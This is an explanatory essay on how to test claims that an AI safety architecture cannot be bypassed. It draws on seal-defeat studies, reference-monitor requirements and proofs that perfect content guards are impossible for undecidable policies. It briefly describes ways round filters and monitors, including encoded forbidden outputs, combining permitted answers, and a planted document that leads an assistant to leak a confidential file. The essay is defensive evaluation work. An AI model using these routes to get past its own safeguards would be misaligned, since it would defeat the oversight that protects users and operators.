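# How to judge claims that an AI safety architecture is tamper-proof

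## What "tamper-proof" means for an AI system

A safety architecture is the whole arrangement of safeguards in and around an AI model. A safeguard is any part of a system meant to prevent a specific kind of harmful output or action, such as writing instructions for a weapon or deleting a customer's files. Developers, vendors and independent authors sometimes call an architecture tamper-proof, or say that nobody can bypass it, often before anyone else has tested it. A bypass here means any input, modification or sequence of steps after which a safeguard fails to prevent what it was meant to prevent.

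Makers of seals, locks and cryptographic hardware used the word "tamper-proof" long before AI developers did, and many engineers in those fields now distrust it. Their reasons also apply to AI systems, with the added complication that much of an AI system follows rules that nobody wrote.

### The parts of a safety architecture

Developers who keep their most capable models on their own servers usually combine several safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists training interventions, content classifiers and the enforcement of acceptable-use policies. A training intervention changes the model itself, for instance so that it refuses certain requests. A content classifier is a separate program that scores the model's inputs and outputs and blocks those that score as harmful. Enforcing an acceptable-use policy means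 identifying customers who misuse the service and closing their accounts.

The model and the classifiers are learned components, meaning their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs look right on the training examples. The result contains no line of code for refusing questions about nerve agents, so an engineer generally has to run a learned filter on a particular message to see what it will do.

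A written component is ordinary software. A program that permits only payments below a fixed limit might be twenty lines long. An engineer can read every line and work out what the program will do with any amount, including amounts nobody has tested.

Developers accept learned filters, which are less readable than written rules, because many harms have no exact description. A programmer can write down the rule "Never call the payments tool", but not "Never help someone plan a poisoning", since the same question about dosage could come from a nurse or a murderer, in any language and any phrasing. A learned filter can catch wordings that its makers never thought of, but they also cannot list the wordings it will miss.

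The example system is an invented office assistant with three parts. A language model reads the user's requests and writes replies. A learned filter checks the model's text and blocks whatever it scores as harmful. The model can also make tool calls, which are requests for other software to do things such as search a calendar or send an email. A short fixed program lets a tool call through only if the tool is on a written list. In its brochure, the vendor describes the whole system as tamper-proof.

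### The vocabulary of hardware security

Makers of cryptographic modules, the chips and boxes that hold secret keys for banks and governments, use more careful terms. The US federal standard for these modules, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012, which has four security levels (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Standards*). atsec (2019), a company that tests such modules, summarises the physical requirements for each level. Level 1 requires only production-grade components. Level 2 adds tamper evidence and an opaque cover. At level 3, the module must detect and respond to tampering with its covers and doors, and it needs a strong enclosure or coating. At level 4, the detection and response must extend to the whole envelope. AMD's *Physical Security*, a guide to the standard, defines "response" as the immediate erasure of all the module's unprotected secrets.

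None of the four levels in that summary is "tamper-proof". *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the newer edition of the international standard from ISO/IEC, warns in its introduction that conformity is "not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure".

The hardware terms have rough counterparts in AI systems.

| Term | For a device | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
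| Tamper-resistant | Tampering costs more time, skill or money | A model that needs a lot of retraining before its refusals disappear |
| Tamper-evident | Tampering leaves a trace that an inspector can find later | A stored fingerprint of the parameter file, which stops matching if someone alters the file |
| Tamper-responding | The device senses tampering and acts, for example by erasing its keys | A service that cuts off an account when a monitor detects an attack |
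| Tamper-proof | No tampering can succeed | No bypass exists |

A system can have any of the first three properties and still have a known bypass. For example, a vendor with good evidence that its system is tamper-evident has shown that a customer could find out about a modification afterwards, which is useful but does not prevent the modification.

The hardware definition of tampering, interfering with the device, is also too narrow for an AI system. Someone can get a forbidden answer from the example system by typing an odd request into its chat window, without changing the parameters, the filter or the list of tools. "Tamper-proof" in the brochure therefore has to cover ordinary use as well as modification, which makes it a much larger promise for an AI system than for a steel box.

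### What happened to 244 seals

The best-documented case against the word comes from physical seals, the tags and loops on cargo containers, utility meters and stores of nuclear material. A lock resists entry, while a seal only records that someone got in. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, objected to calling any seal tamper-proof, because the word implies an invincibility that is "unlikely and wholly unprovable". (A seal that nobody could tamper with would also be useless as a seal, since it could never show evidence of tampering.)

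Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years attacking seals. They counted a seal as defeated only if an attacker could remove it and then put it or a counterfeit back without detection. Cutting it off didn't count, because the inspector would notice. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team closely studied 244 designs and defeated all of them. Half were for critical, high-security uses, and 46 were in use somewhere in the world for nuclear safeguards. The fastest attack on each seal took 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds, and none took more than about half an hour. The median time to devise a successful attack was 12 minutes. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports the same outcome for 198 seals, but the two sets probably overlap and shouldn't be added together.

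The finding that all 244 seals were defeated is less solid than it sounds, because "defeated" covers evidence of very different strength. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, broke down the evidence for the 393 attacks behind that figure. For 7% of the attacks, the seals' real users or inspectors failed to spot the attack in rigorous blind tests, and for another 7% they failed in more informal ones. For 22%, the users watched a demonstration and agreed that the attack would work, and for 30%, a briefing was enough to convince them. The remaining 34% rest on the team's own judgement, because the team had no user or application to test against. Much of the result is therefore expert opinion, though it comes from people with a long record of attacking seals.

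The finding about price is more relevant to AI filters than the success rate, which can't be carried over to a different technology facing different attackers. Across the 393 attacks, the cost of a seal barely correlated with the time needed to defeat it (a correlation coefficient of 0.10), and an extra dollar per seal added 0.3 seconds on average. Expensive electronic seals did about as badly as cheap mechanical ones. Nobody could have judged a seal's strength by its sophistication or by the importance of what it guarded, and a buyer should be just as slow to judge a safety architecture's strength by the complexity of its diagram.

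The team found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to about 60% of the attacks, often a change in how people installed or inspected the seal, and did not conclude that seals were worthless. Johnston treated vulnerability as a matter of degree, and a good security measure as one that makes attacks harder, more expensive or riskier. The term "tamper-resistant" fits this view if someone specifies how much resistance there is and against whom, but "tamper-proof" does not, because it allows no degrees.

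### Three requirements from 1972

Computer security has an old answer to the question of what a trustworthy safeguard would have to be like. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted to put users with different security clearances on the same computer, where any of them might write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the findings of an expert panel on the problem. The panel proposed that a single mechanism should check every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. It set three requirements for this mechanism:

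- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Here "tamper-proof" is a design requirement that the builders must show they have met, and the third requirement makes that possible. Anderson argued that if nobody can check that the mechanism works correctly in every case, there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

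The panel applied the requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, however, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system is counted as part of the checking mechanism, the mechanism contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system did not resist tampering either, since several penetration exercises had already succeeded.

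The same argument applies to the example system. Its tool-call program can plausibly meet all three requirements: it is short, it can run where neither the user nor the model can alter it, and the vendor can route every tool call through it. But it enforces a narrow rule, so if email is on the list, the program will pass harmful emails as readily as harmless ones. If the vendor relies on the language model to decide which emails are acceptable, the model becomes part of the mechanism, and its size counts against the requirement that the mechanism be short.

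The learned filter does well on two of the requirements. Ordinary software can route all of the model's text through it, and ordinary access controls can keep users from modifying it while it stays on the vendor's servers. It fails the third, which requires complete testing, because no number of test messages is enough.

Even "always invoked" is hard to apply to the refusals that training has built into the language model. The same computation produces both refusals and answers, so there is no separate checking step for an engineer to watch for, and a given request may not produce a refusal. A more obvious problem is size, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has around 120 billion parameters, about 400,000 times the larger figure for GCOS III's instructions. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because a programmer can look up what an instruction means, while a single parameter has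 no definite meaning.

A large network can therefore be hard to tamper with while it is on a well-guarded server, and a vendor can ensure that every message passes through it. But the network cannot meet the third requirement in anything like the sense the panel intended. Once users have a copy of the model, it no longer meets the first requirement either. Casper and colleagues say that such users can trivially disable external filters, and that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards.

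### One success against any number of failures

The claim "nobody can bypass this" covers every attack that an attacker could carry out, so a single working bypass disproves it. A thousand failed attacks show only that the safeguard held against those attacks, and untried ones might still succeed.

For text, the rest of *A* is enormous. Suppose a model reads messages as strings of word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000 to the power of 1,000, or 10 to the power of 5,000, possible messages exactly 1,000 fragments long. A tester who had tried a million messages every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10 to the power of 24. Nearly all of the possible messages are gibberish, and a skilled tester doesn't choose at random, but even a skilled tester tries only a sample and has no list of the attacks that remain.

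Anderson applied this reasoning to the "tiger teams" that were then testing military computers by trying to break into them. A team that gets in has revealed a flaw, but if it fails, the only conclusion is that "the security state of the system is unknown". No team was known to have failed at the time. Johnston and Garcia describe the same difficulty with seals in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*. Their assessments had no clear end point, because the best attack might never be found, or someone else might find it later.

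The two sources disagree about what to conclude from a search that finds no flaws. Johnston and Garcia say such an assessment has zero value, because every security device has vulnerabilities and the assessors must have missed them. Their experience with seals supports that premise, but they cannot prove it for every present and future device. Anderson's "unknown" is the safer reading when the question is whether any flaw exists at all. A failed search by capable people may still be good evidence for a narrower claim, such as that a certain kind of attacker will probably not succeed within a week.

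Claims about all cases can sometimes be proved. Mathematicians do this routinely, and an engineer can settle such a claim about the tool-call program by reading the code that compares a tool's name with the list. Formal verification uses the same idea to prove that a mathematical model of a system meets an exact specification in every case the model covers. Testing alone can't prove a claim about all cases unless there are few enough to try them all.

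### What "unverified" means

If a vendor calls an architecture tamper-proof and nobody has produced either a bypass or adequate evidence that none exists, the claim is unverified. This doesn't mean that the claim is false or the vendor dishonest, and the architecture may turn out to be very good. The record with seals is a reason to be suspicious of the word "tamper-proof", but it doesn't prove that an unexamined product can be bypassed.

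The person making the claim owes the evidence. Anyone can say that a system cannot be bypassed, but a serious attempt to find out takes skilled people, time and access to the design, and the vendor has the design. The rules for cryptographic modules already require vendors to provide evidence. According to NIST, vendors must supply supporting information to an accredited independent laboratory, which tests the module, and a joint US and Canadian programme reviews the results before validating it. A module that has not been through this process may be excellent, but its maker cannot call it validated because no critic has broken it. Likewise, the vendor of the example system cannot answer a customer's request for evidence by challenging the customer to find a bypass.

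## Rewriting the claim so that it can be tested

The brochure for the example system also promises that the assistant "cannot be bypassed". Before anyone can look for evidence, somebody has to rewrite that promise as a statement that could turn out to be false. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard on the vocabulary of assurance, defines a claim as a true-false statement about an unambiguously defined property. The statement should also set limits on the property's values and on the uncertainty, and specify how long and under what conditions the claim applies. The brochure doesn't define the property or provide any of these details.

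For an AI safeguard, a testable claim fills six fields:

1. the event that the safeguard should prevent;
2. the part of the system that prevents it;
3. what the attacker knows and has access to;
4. what the attacker can spend, in time, money, skill and attempts;
5. the failure rate that the claim tolerates;
6. the conditions and period of use.

### How the fields work

Burglary ratings for safes are an example of a claim with most of these fields filled. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, a safe earns the TL-15 rating if two skilled attackers with listed tools can neither open the door nor make a hole of at least six square inches in 15 minutes, counting only the time a tool is in use. The same manufacturer's *UL Rated Safes* adds that these testers study the drawings and engineering specifications beforehand. The rating also specifies which part of the safe is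 tested. UL (2009), the testing company behind the ratings, lists TL-15 as a test of the door and front face, and a separate class, TL-15X6, as a test of the door and body. Cutting through the back of a TL-15 safe therefore does not refute its rating.

Developers often have to derive the first field from a rule for users. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute advises them to turn a usage policy such as "users may not carry out cyber attacks with the model" into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyber attacks with the model. The requirement describes the system, so the system can fail it, whereas the policy only tells users how to behave and stays in force however many of them break it. The institute also recommends naming the threat actors and any assumptions.

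Hardware evaluators already describe the attacker in some detail. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, rates an attack by how long it takes and by the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it, and equipment. Evaluators then state which level of attacker the product resists. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification body FMV, gives the example of an evaluation that assures resistance only against attackers of "Basic" potential, the lowest of five categories. Buyers then know that the evaluation gives no assurance against attackers in the four higher categories.

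The claim needs to state whether its failure rate is per message or per attacker. Suppose a vendor promises that at most one attack message in 1,000 will get past the filter, and an attacker can send 10,000 messages. About ten could get through without breaking the promise, and the attacker may need only one. A failure rate per attacker, for a stated number of messages, is usually closer to what a customer wants to know.

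Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) why a claim needs a period. A prediction that someone will guess a certain six-character password can't be refuted if it has no date, because the break-in could always happen next year. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Critics can refute a vendor's undated promise that its architecture won't be bypassed, but nobody can confirm it by watching. If both sides agree on six months, the critic's prediction and the vendor's promise can both be checked when the six months end, provided that somebody would notice a bypass when it happened.

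### Three claims about the example system

The brochure's sentence covers parts that work in different ways, so the vendor should split it. This is normal in assurance work. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* explains that engineers break a claim into sub-claims they can evaluate separately. For the example system, there are at least three sub-claims: no unlisted tool call runs, the filter blocks harmful text, and the whole system prevents harm. The table gives one possible version of each, with invented numbers.

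| Field | Tool calls | Harmful text | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A tool that is not on the written list runs | A user receives usable instructions for making one of ten listed poisons, as judged by two outside chemists | A file marked confidential reaches someone outside the customer's company without a user's approval |
| Part | The fixed program | The learned filter | The model, filter and program together |
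| Knowledge and access | Knows the whole design and can send the assistant any text, but cannot alter the vendor's servers | A paying customer who knows that there is a filter but cannot see its scores | An outsider who can send the customer emails and documents |
| Budget | Unlimited messages and time | 40 hours and 10,000 messages | One month and $50,000 |
| Tolerated failure rate | None | At most 1 such attacker in 20 succeeds even once, and the filter blocks at most 1 harmless reply in 200 | At most 1 such attacker in 100 succeeds |
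| Conditions and period | Every call goes through the program, until someone changes the program, the list or the route | Current model and filter, English text, six months | Current version, default settings, one year |

A single unlisted tool call would refute the first claim. The evidence should come from the tools' own logs, because a call that bypassed the program would not appear in the program's log. An engineer could also refute the claim without an attack by finding a mistake in the code that compares names with the list.

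A single successful attack on the filter refutes the brochure's claim, but the second claim in the table allows some successes. Suppose the vendor recruits 100 attackers who fit the description and 15 of them succeed. If the true success rate were 1 in 20, 15 or more would succeed in fewer than one in a thousand such trials, so the claim is almost certainly false. The customer can separately measure how often the filter blocks harmless replies during ordinary office work. If it blocks more of them than the claim allows, the claim is false even if no attacker succeeds.

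The third claim can be false while the other two are true. For example, an outsider could send the customer a document, and the assistant, after reading it, could email the outsider a confidential sales spreadsheet. The other two claims would still hold, because email is on the list and the spreadsheet contains nothing about poisons. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) explains why adding a stricter check at the same point may not help. A gateway can enforce rules on the calls it can block, but if an acceptable and an unacceptable situation provide it with the same information, no guard placed there can allow all the acceptable calls and only those. If the program receives only an address and an attachment, it cannot determine whether a user approved the email. The vendor would have to supply more information, such as a record of the user's confirmation, or block approved and unapproved emails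 alike.

Rewriting also narrowed the third claim the most. "Harm" in the brochure might include lost files, bad medical advice or an insulting email to a client, but the table covers only one kind of leak. A customer who cares about other harms should ask for a table row for each, and will probably find that the vendor has evidence for only a few.

### A version that is false before any test

Suppose the vendor objects to allowing any failures and rewrites the second claim to promise that the filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For some policies, such a filter is mathematically impossible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which one can exist.

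They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict of "block" or "pass". It may itself be a language model. A policy is decidable if there is an algorithm that, given any output, always finishes and correctly reports whether the policy forbids it. A perfect guard never passes a forbidden output and never blocks a permitted one. Their Theorem 1 states that for a model that can produce every finite string, a perfect guard is possible if and only if the policy is decidable.

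One direction is easy. If an algorithm decides the policy, the vendor can use that algorithm as the guard. For the other direction, assume that somebody has a perfect guard, and use it to build a decision algorithm:

1. Take any string whose status is in doubt.
2. The guard expects a prompt as well as an output, so look for a prompt that could have produced the string. Go through all combinations of prompts and random choices in a fixed order, running the model on each. The search must end, because the model can produce every string.
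3. Give the guard that prompt and the string.
4. The guard is perfect, so it blocks the string if the policy forbids it and passes it otherwise.

These steps determine whether any given string complies with the policy, so the policy is decidable. If no algorithm can decide a policy, no amount of training can produce a perfect guard for it.

If a policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many of the pairs of prompts and strings from the search. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes on these pairs, a programmer could put the corrections in a table, and the guard plus the table would decide the policy. A guard that never lets a forbidden output through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

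### Which policies are undecidable

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, shows that a large class of policies is undecidable. No algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. Take any program P, and write a second program that simulates P, without affecting anything outside the simulation, and then deletes a file if P finishes. The checker's answer for the second program would tell us whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues prove a version for the actions that programs take while running,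 because a program can do damage without ever returning a result.

Some policies are undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly check every possible output against them. Language models write code, so one such policy is "never output a program that would delete a customer's files." "Never output a false statement" is another if it covers all of arithmetic, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, because a simple program can scan any text for those phrases.

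"Never output harmful text" is harder to classify, because there is no set for an algorithm to decide until somebody specifies which texts are harmful. Amer and colleagues prove undecidability for messages that lead their recipient to a harmful action, but they assume an idealised recipient that carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They state that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

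In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied Rice's theorem to language model filters and concluded that no filter can reliably determine whether a program description is permissible when the rule concerns what the program does. This gives the negative half of Theorem 1 for one class of policies. Amer and colleagues extended it to every undecidable policy and added the positive half, from which a vendor can learn when a perfect guard is available.

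Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length. They therefore offered a second argument that covers short outputs. A forbidden message is still forbidden in encoded form if its recipient can decode it, and the filter has no information about what the recipient can decode. If the model can apply any encoding that a user describes, any output might be an encoded forbidden message, so a consistent filter would have to permit everything or nothing. The argument applies only if the model carries out such instructions reliably. They noted that models of the time often made mistakes, though access to software tools could make up for that.

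Glukhov and colleagues also pointed out that a user can obtain permitted answers separately and combine them into a forbidden one. They compared this to an Isaac Asimov plot in which several robots each carry out a step that looks innocent and together poison someone. The user has to know how the pieces fit, which limits the danger in practice, and they recommended judging it case by case. This also matters for the third claim about the example system, because a series of permitted tool calls can have a result that nobody would have permitted.

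They concluded from this that relying on language models to detect forbidden content is "fundamentally misguided", and that developers should borrow from computer security, for example by controlling which users and data sources can access which tools. The recommendation is sensible, but the proofs don't fully support the verdict on filters. A filter with no guarantee may still stop most attackers, and only measurements can show whether it does.

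### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 is easy to overuse, and Amer and colleagues spend much of their paper on its limits. The most important limit for a buyer is that the theorem doesn't set an average error rate. In any pattern of ordinary use, some finite collection of outputs accounts for more than 99.9% of uses. A guard could pass the permitted outputs in that collection and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one less than once in a thousand uses. It would still make infinitely many errors, but all on outputs that hardly ever occur.

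However, a low average failure rate is not very reassuring if attackers choose the inputs. Suppose that one use in 10,000 is hostile, that a hostile user gets a forbidden output past the guard one time in five, and that each success costs at least $1 million. The expected loss is at least $20 per use, even though attacks succeed in only one use in 50,000. The same calculation applies to decidable policies. It is a reason to state the attacker and the failure rate together, as Amer and colleagues recommend for any rule about the meaning or effect of outputs.

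The theorem also allows for a guard that blocks every forbidden output, since a guard could do this by blocking all outputs, although it would then be useless. A vendor who promises only that nothing forbidden gets through has therefore not contradicted the theorem, but the customer needs to know what else the guard blocks. Blocking permitted outputs can also reduce safety, since the guard might withhold a warning or a remedy.

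Most deployed models stop at some maximum number of word fragments, so their set of possible outputs is finite. A complete table of verdicts on those outputs would be a perfect guard, so a critic cannot refute the example system just by citing Theorem 1 if its replies have a maximum length. This helps the vendor very little, because the table would have more entries than anyone could write down. The theorem still refutes the general promise of a method that perfectly sorts programs of any length by what they do. A vendor who narrows the claim to outputs of limited length has to explain what makes this particular filter perfect on them.

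Finally, exact enforcement is possible for decidable policies, some of which are useful. Amer and colleagues distinguish a guard, which checks a program's text before it runs, from a monitor, which observes its actions and can stop it. No guard can determine from the text of every program whether it will take a forbidden action. A monitor doesn't need to predict this, because it stops the program when the next action is on the forbidden list. Enforcement is exact if the list is fixed, the monitor observes every action, and it can stop each one in time. The tool-call program in the example system is a monitor of this kind, with a list of permitted tools instead of forbidden ones, so Theorem 1 doesn't rule out the first claim. Showing that this particular program works correctly would take a proof about its code.

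A monitor loses its advantage over a guard if it has to judge content. When the forbidden event is the delivery of a text that breaks an undecidable policy, the monitor must classify the text before delivery, just as a guard must. A monitor can therefore enforce "only listed tools may run", but to enforce "no harmful email may leave" it would have to solve the same classification problem as a filter.

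Even rules about actions can become too complicated to check. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that if a policy language allows two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero, no algorithm can always determine whether a policy written in it ever forbids anything. An algorithm can always answer such questions under tighter restrictions, including that rules compare counters only with fixed numbers, as in "at most ten emails per session". A vendor who wants customers to be able to check the rules has good reason to keep the language this simple.

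### Claims that resist rewriting

Some claims can't be put into the six fields, usually because the people making them avoid saying what would count as failure. The most common sign is an undefined term, which an exact number can hide. In *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, Alabdulatif (2026) audited twelve studies that derived cryptographic keys from proteins, DNA and similar material. Some reported "key spaces" of up to millions of bits. These figures measured things like the length of a biological description, but security depends on how much an attacker would have to guess. In one type of scheme, the secret was only a choice from a public set of proteins, and Alabdulatif recovered keys by searching 647 candidates, or about 9.3 bits. Only one person coded the studies for the audit, but the recovered keys don't depend on that coding. A vendor who advertises "military-grade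 alignment" or "a thousand layers of protection" should likewise have to explain what an attacker must overcome.

Another sign is a threat model that changes after each counterexample. Suppose a customer gets past the example system's filter with a pasted document, and the vendor replies that pasted documents were never in scope. The next month someone gets past it in French, and the vendor excludes French. If this continues, the claim eventually covers only the attacks that don't work. Herley describes an honest version of this process, in which an attacker does something the threat model didn't cover and the defenders add a new goal to cover it. This is good engineering, but it shows that meeting the old goals was not enough, so the vendor should record the old claim as refuted and publish the new one with its own date and evidence.

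The last sign is that a safeguard's success is measured by its own detections. "Our filter stopped every attack it detected" would be true of a filter that detected almost nothing. *Measuring a scaffold from inside*, an operator's account of software built around a language model for learners, contains a less obvious case. The operator claims that no internal blocks of text leak into what learners see, and commendably makes this claim about live use as well as tests. The evidence from live use is that several counters have stayed at zero since a fix on 17 July. But these counters only count leaks that the operator's checks catch, so they would also stay at zero if a leak took a form that none of the checks recognised. The paper's subtitle openly calls the method self-measurement, and the claim may well be true. To test it, somebody other than the operator would have to read a random sample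 of what learners saw.

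## Checking arguments that appeal to physical law

Some developers argue that nobody can bypass their safeguard because it relies on a law of physics, which nobody can break. A law that ruled out every bypass would prove this without any testing. In most such arguments, however, the safeguard only resembles something the law applies to.

### Two appeals to physics

KAIROS Substrate, a program by AnankeLabs, sits between an AI agent and its tools. It intercepts each action the agent proposes and rejects it if a calculated safety margin is too low. AnankeLabs says that an AI system deals with KAIROS "the exact same way we deal with gravity" and that the program "cannot be bypassed". The product page contains no test figures, but it describes a cryptographic protocol that lets human operators with the right credentials override some rejections.

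AnankeLabs' *Substrate* calculates a system's stability by dividing a "buffer" (Γ) by "agency" (Λ), and claims that collapse is certain if the result is less than 1. The developer applies this equation to many fields. In AI safety, Λ is the model's capability and Γ is the "alignment constraint". In supply chains, Λ is supplier concentration and Γ is inventory.

A ratio has a natural threshold at 1 only if both quantities have the same units. Suppose a warehouse holds 40 pallets of 50 boxes each, and its supplier concentration is 100 on some index. Dividing the stock by the concentration gives a stability of 0.4 if someone counts pallets and 20 if someone counts boxes. Newton's law of gravity avoids this problem by including a constant that physicists have measured. KAIROS instead relies on software adapters to translate each field's data into Λ and Γ, so the adapter's designer determines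 where the threshold falls.

AnankeLabs' *Calibrating the AI Safety Adapter* explains how this works for AI agents. The buffer is the lowest of six scores, which include the completeness of the logs, the availability of human reviewers, and a safety classifier's reported confidence. The program passes an action only if the buffer is at or above a floor that the operator chooses. On 57,600 simulated actions from ordinary harmless work, the program flagged 3.55% with the floor at 0.20 and 0.02% with the floor at 0.05. A floor like this is a common engineering choice, not a physical constant like the strength of gravity. The developer acknowledges that all the data were synthetic and that none of the 144 settings behind them had strong support in published sources.

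The main evidence that KAIROS blocks dangerous actions comes from a study in which AnankeLabs ran six tasks 20 times each in a sandbox. KAIROS could intervene in half of the 120 runs, and in those it rejected all 48 calls to risky tools. The testers had already labelled the tools as safe or risky and set the model's alignment score themselves, so the result shows that KAIROS follows its labels. In one task they pressed the model to keep retrying a rejected tool, but they describe no attempt to disguise a risky action, falsify the scores or reach a tool by another route.

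The developer's other evidence has similar limits. The "proof" in AnankeLabs' *CI-Gated Proof of Correctness* is a set of 52 test scenarios, all of which the program passed. AnankeLabs' *The Physics of Survival* cites simulations in which agents with a hard safety floor did up to 167 times better at long-term survival than agents without one. The developer programmed the simulated worlds, and applying the result to a language model requires the same translation into Λ and Γ.

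KAIROS runs separately from the model and always gives the same decision for the same inputs and configuration. These are useful properties for a mechanism that checks every action, like the one Anderson's panel described in 1972. But its decisions depend on measurements that the customer's own system supplies, as AnankeLabs explains in its *Substrate Overview*. The company also warns in the same documentation that one of the three versions is only advisory and should not be the sole means of enforcement.

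The second appeal to physics is a manifesto on Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission. *The Physics of Trust* rejects external filters, which it compares to prison guards, and calls for models whose internal structure makes them safe. According to the manifesto, such a model "cannot violate its own nature", because "the physics of its lattice" defines that nature. The manifesto contains no measurements. It also claims that the model's safe properties will weaken gradually, in proportion to the stress on it. That might be a good way to fail, but it contradicts the first claim, since enough stress would presumably overcome those properties. Remy Wehrung, a reader who sympathised with much of the argument, replied that AI safety "does not emerge from closed-form physical laws".

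The manifesto names a framework called Digital Neutron. *Digital Neutron Ω* (2026), a draft paper that appears to describe a version of it, reports tests of a method that pulls a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, towards their usual values. On one 48-layer model, the method reduced the average "drift" in these numbers by about 15% to 25%, depending on the length of the text. In the longest test, the largest spike fell by only about 1%, from 0.314 to 0.310, although the abstract gives reductions of 16% to 50%. The draft predicts better safety as a result, but it reports no test of harmful outputs or bypasses, and it lists the effect on accuracy as still to be measured. Even if drift matters for safety, the method leaves at least three quarters of it in place, so it does not work like a law without exceptions.

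### What an argument from analogy needs

A comparison with gravity could still be a good argument. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy: two things are alike in some known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has it too.

Shared features alone are not enough to justify an argument by analogy. Bartha borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with "is congruent with" among line segments. Both relations hold between a thing and itself, and both work in either direction. If either relation holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so, because swans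 flock for biological reasons that have no counterpart in geometry.

The philosopher Mary Hesse made this point systematic by arranging analogies in a table, with a column for each of the two things compared and a row for each similarity. Within each column, she looked for a causal connection between the shared features and the further feature the argument infers. She accepted the argument only if the same kind of connection could hold in the second column and there was no known difference between the two things in what is essential to that connection. She also required the two things to share observable features. Bartha rejects this requirement because the things compared in many good analogies in mathematics and physics share only their structure. He also finds the demand for causes slightly too strict, since a strong correlation may be enough. John Norton, another philosopher of science,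 argues that no general rule makes analogies work and that each one depends on particular facts about the thing in question.

Here is such a table for KAIROS and gravity.

| | Gravity | KAIROS |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | The same conditions always produce the same fall | The same inputs and configuration always produce the same decision |
| Shared feature | Nobody can argue with it | The model cannot talk the program into a different rule |
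| Why nobody can avoid it | It acts on everything with mass, and nobody has to install it | It acts only on requests that reach it, using measurements from other software |
| Further feature | Nobody can bypass it | This needs separate evidence |

KAIROS and gravity do share these features, but the features don't explain why nobody can escape gravity. A cheap padlock also responds to the same key in the same way every time and can't be persuaded to open, yet it is easy to break. Gravity is inescapable because it acts on all matter everywhere, whereas KAIROS depends on its customers to connect it to every tool, keep it running and supply it with accurate measurements.

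Both examples also mention bridges, which are a better comparison but don't support the argument. A bridge obeys the law of gravity whether it stands or falls, and an AI system still obeys every law of physics when someone has bypassed it. Engineers trust a particular bridge because they have calculated its loads, tested its materials and inspected the structure.

Analogies are a good source of hypotheses. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, crooked path and ability to melt metals. Pointed metal objects attracted the fluid, so he thought they would probably attract lightning too. He wrote, "Let the experiment be made." A developer who finds gravity a helpful way to think about a safeguard can also test the analogy, by inviting people to try to get around the safeguard.

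### Energy, entropy and conservation in a trained network

Words from physics are common in machine learning, and some of them refer to real mathematics. Suppose the vendor of the example system trains its language model to minimise this sum, averaged over a set of training examples:

error on the task + w × penalty for harmful text

The number w determines how much the penalty counts. The vendor calls the penalty "harm energy" and says the model settles into the state of lowest energy, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

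A force acts on the ball at all times, wherever it is. The training program, by contrast, adjusts the model's parameters only during training, and only to lower the average penalty. If the penalty runs from 0 to 1, an average of 0.001 over a million examples could still include 1,000 examples that receive the full penalty. Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and no force pulls the model back if an unusual message leads it towards harmful text. Training may still have made harmful replies much rarer, even for messages it never covered. Testers can measure this tendency, but the mathematics does not rule out exceptions.

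Some properties of networks do hold without exception. At each step, a typical language model gives every word fragment in its vocabulary a score, and then converts the scores z into probabilities p with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

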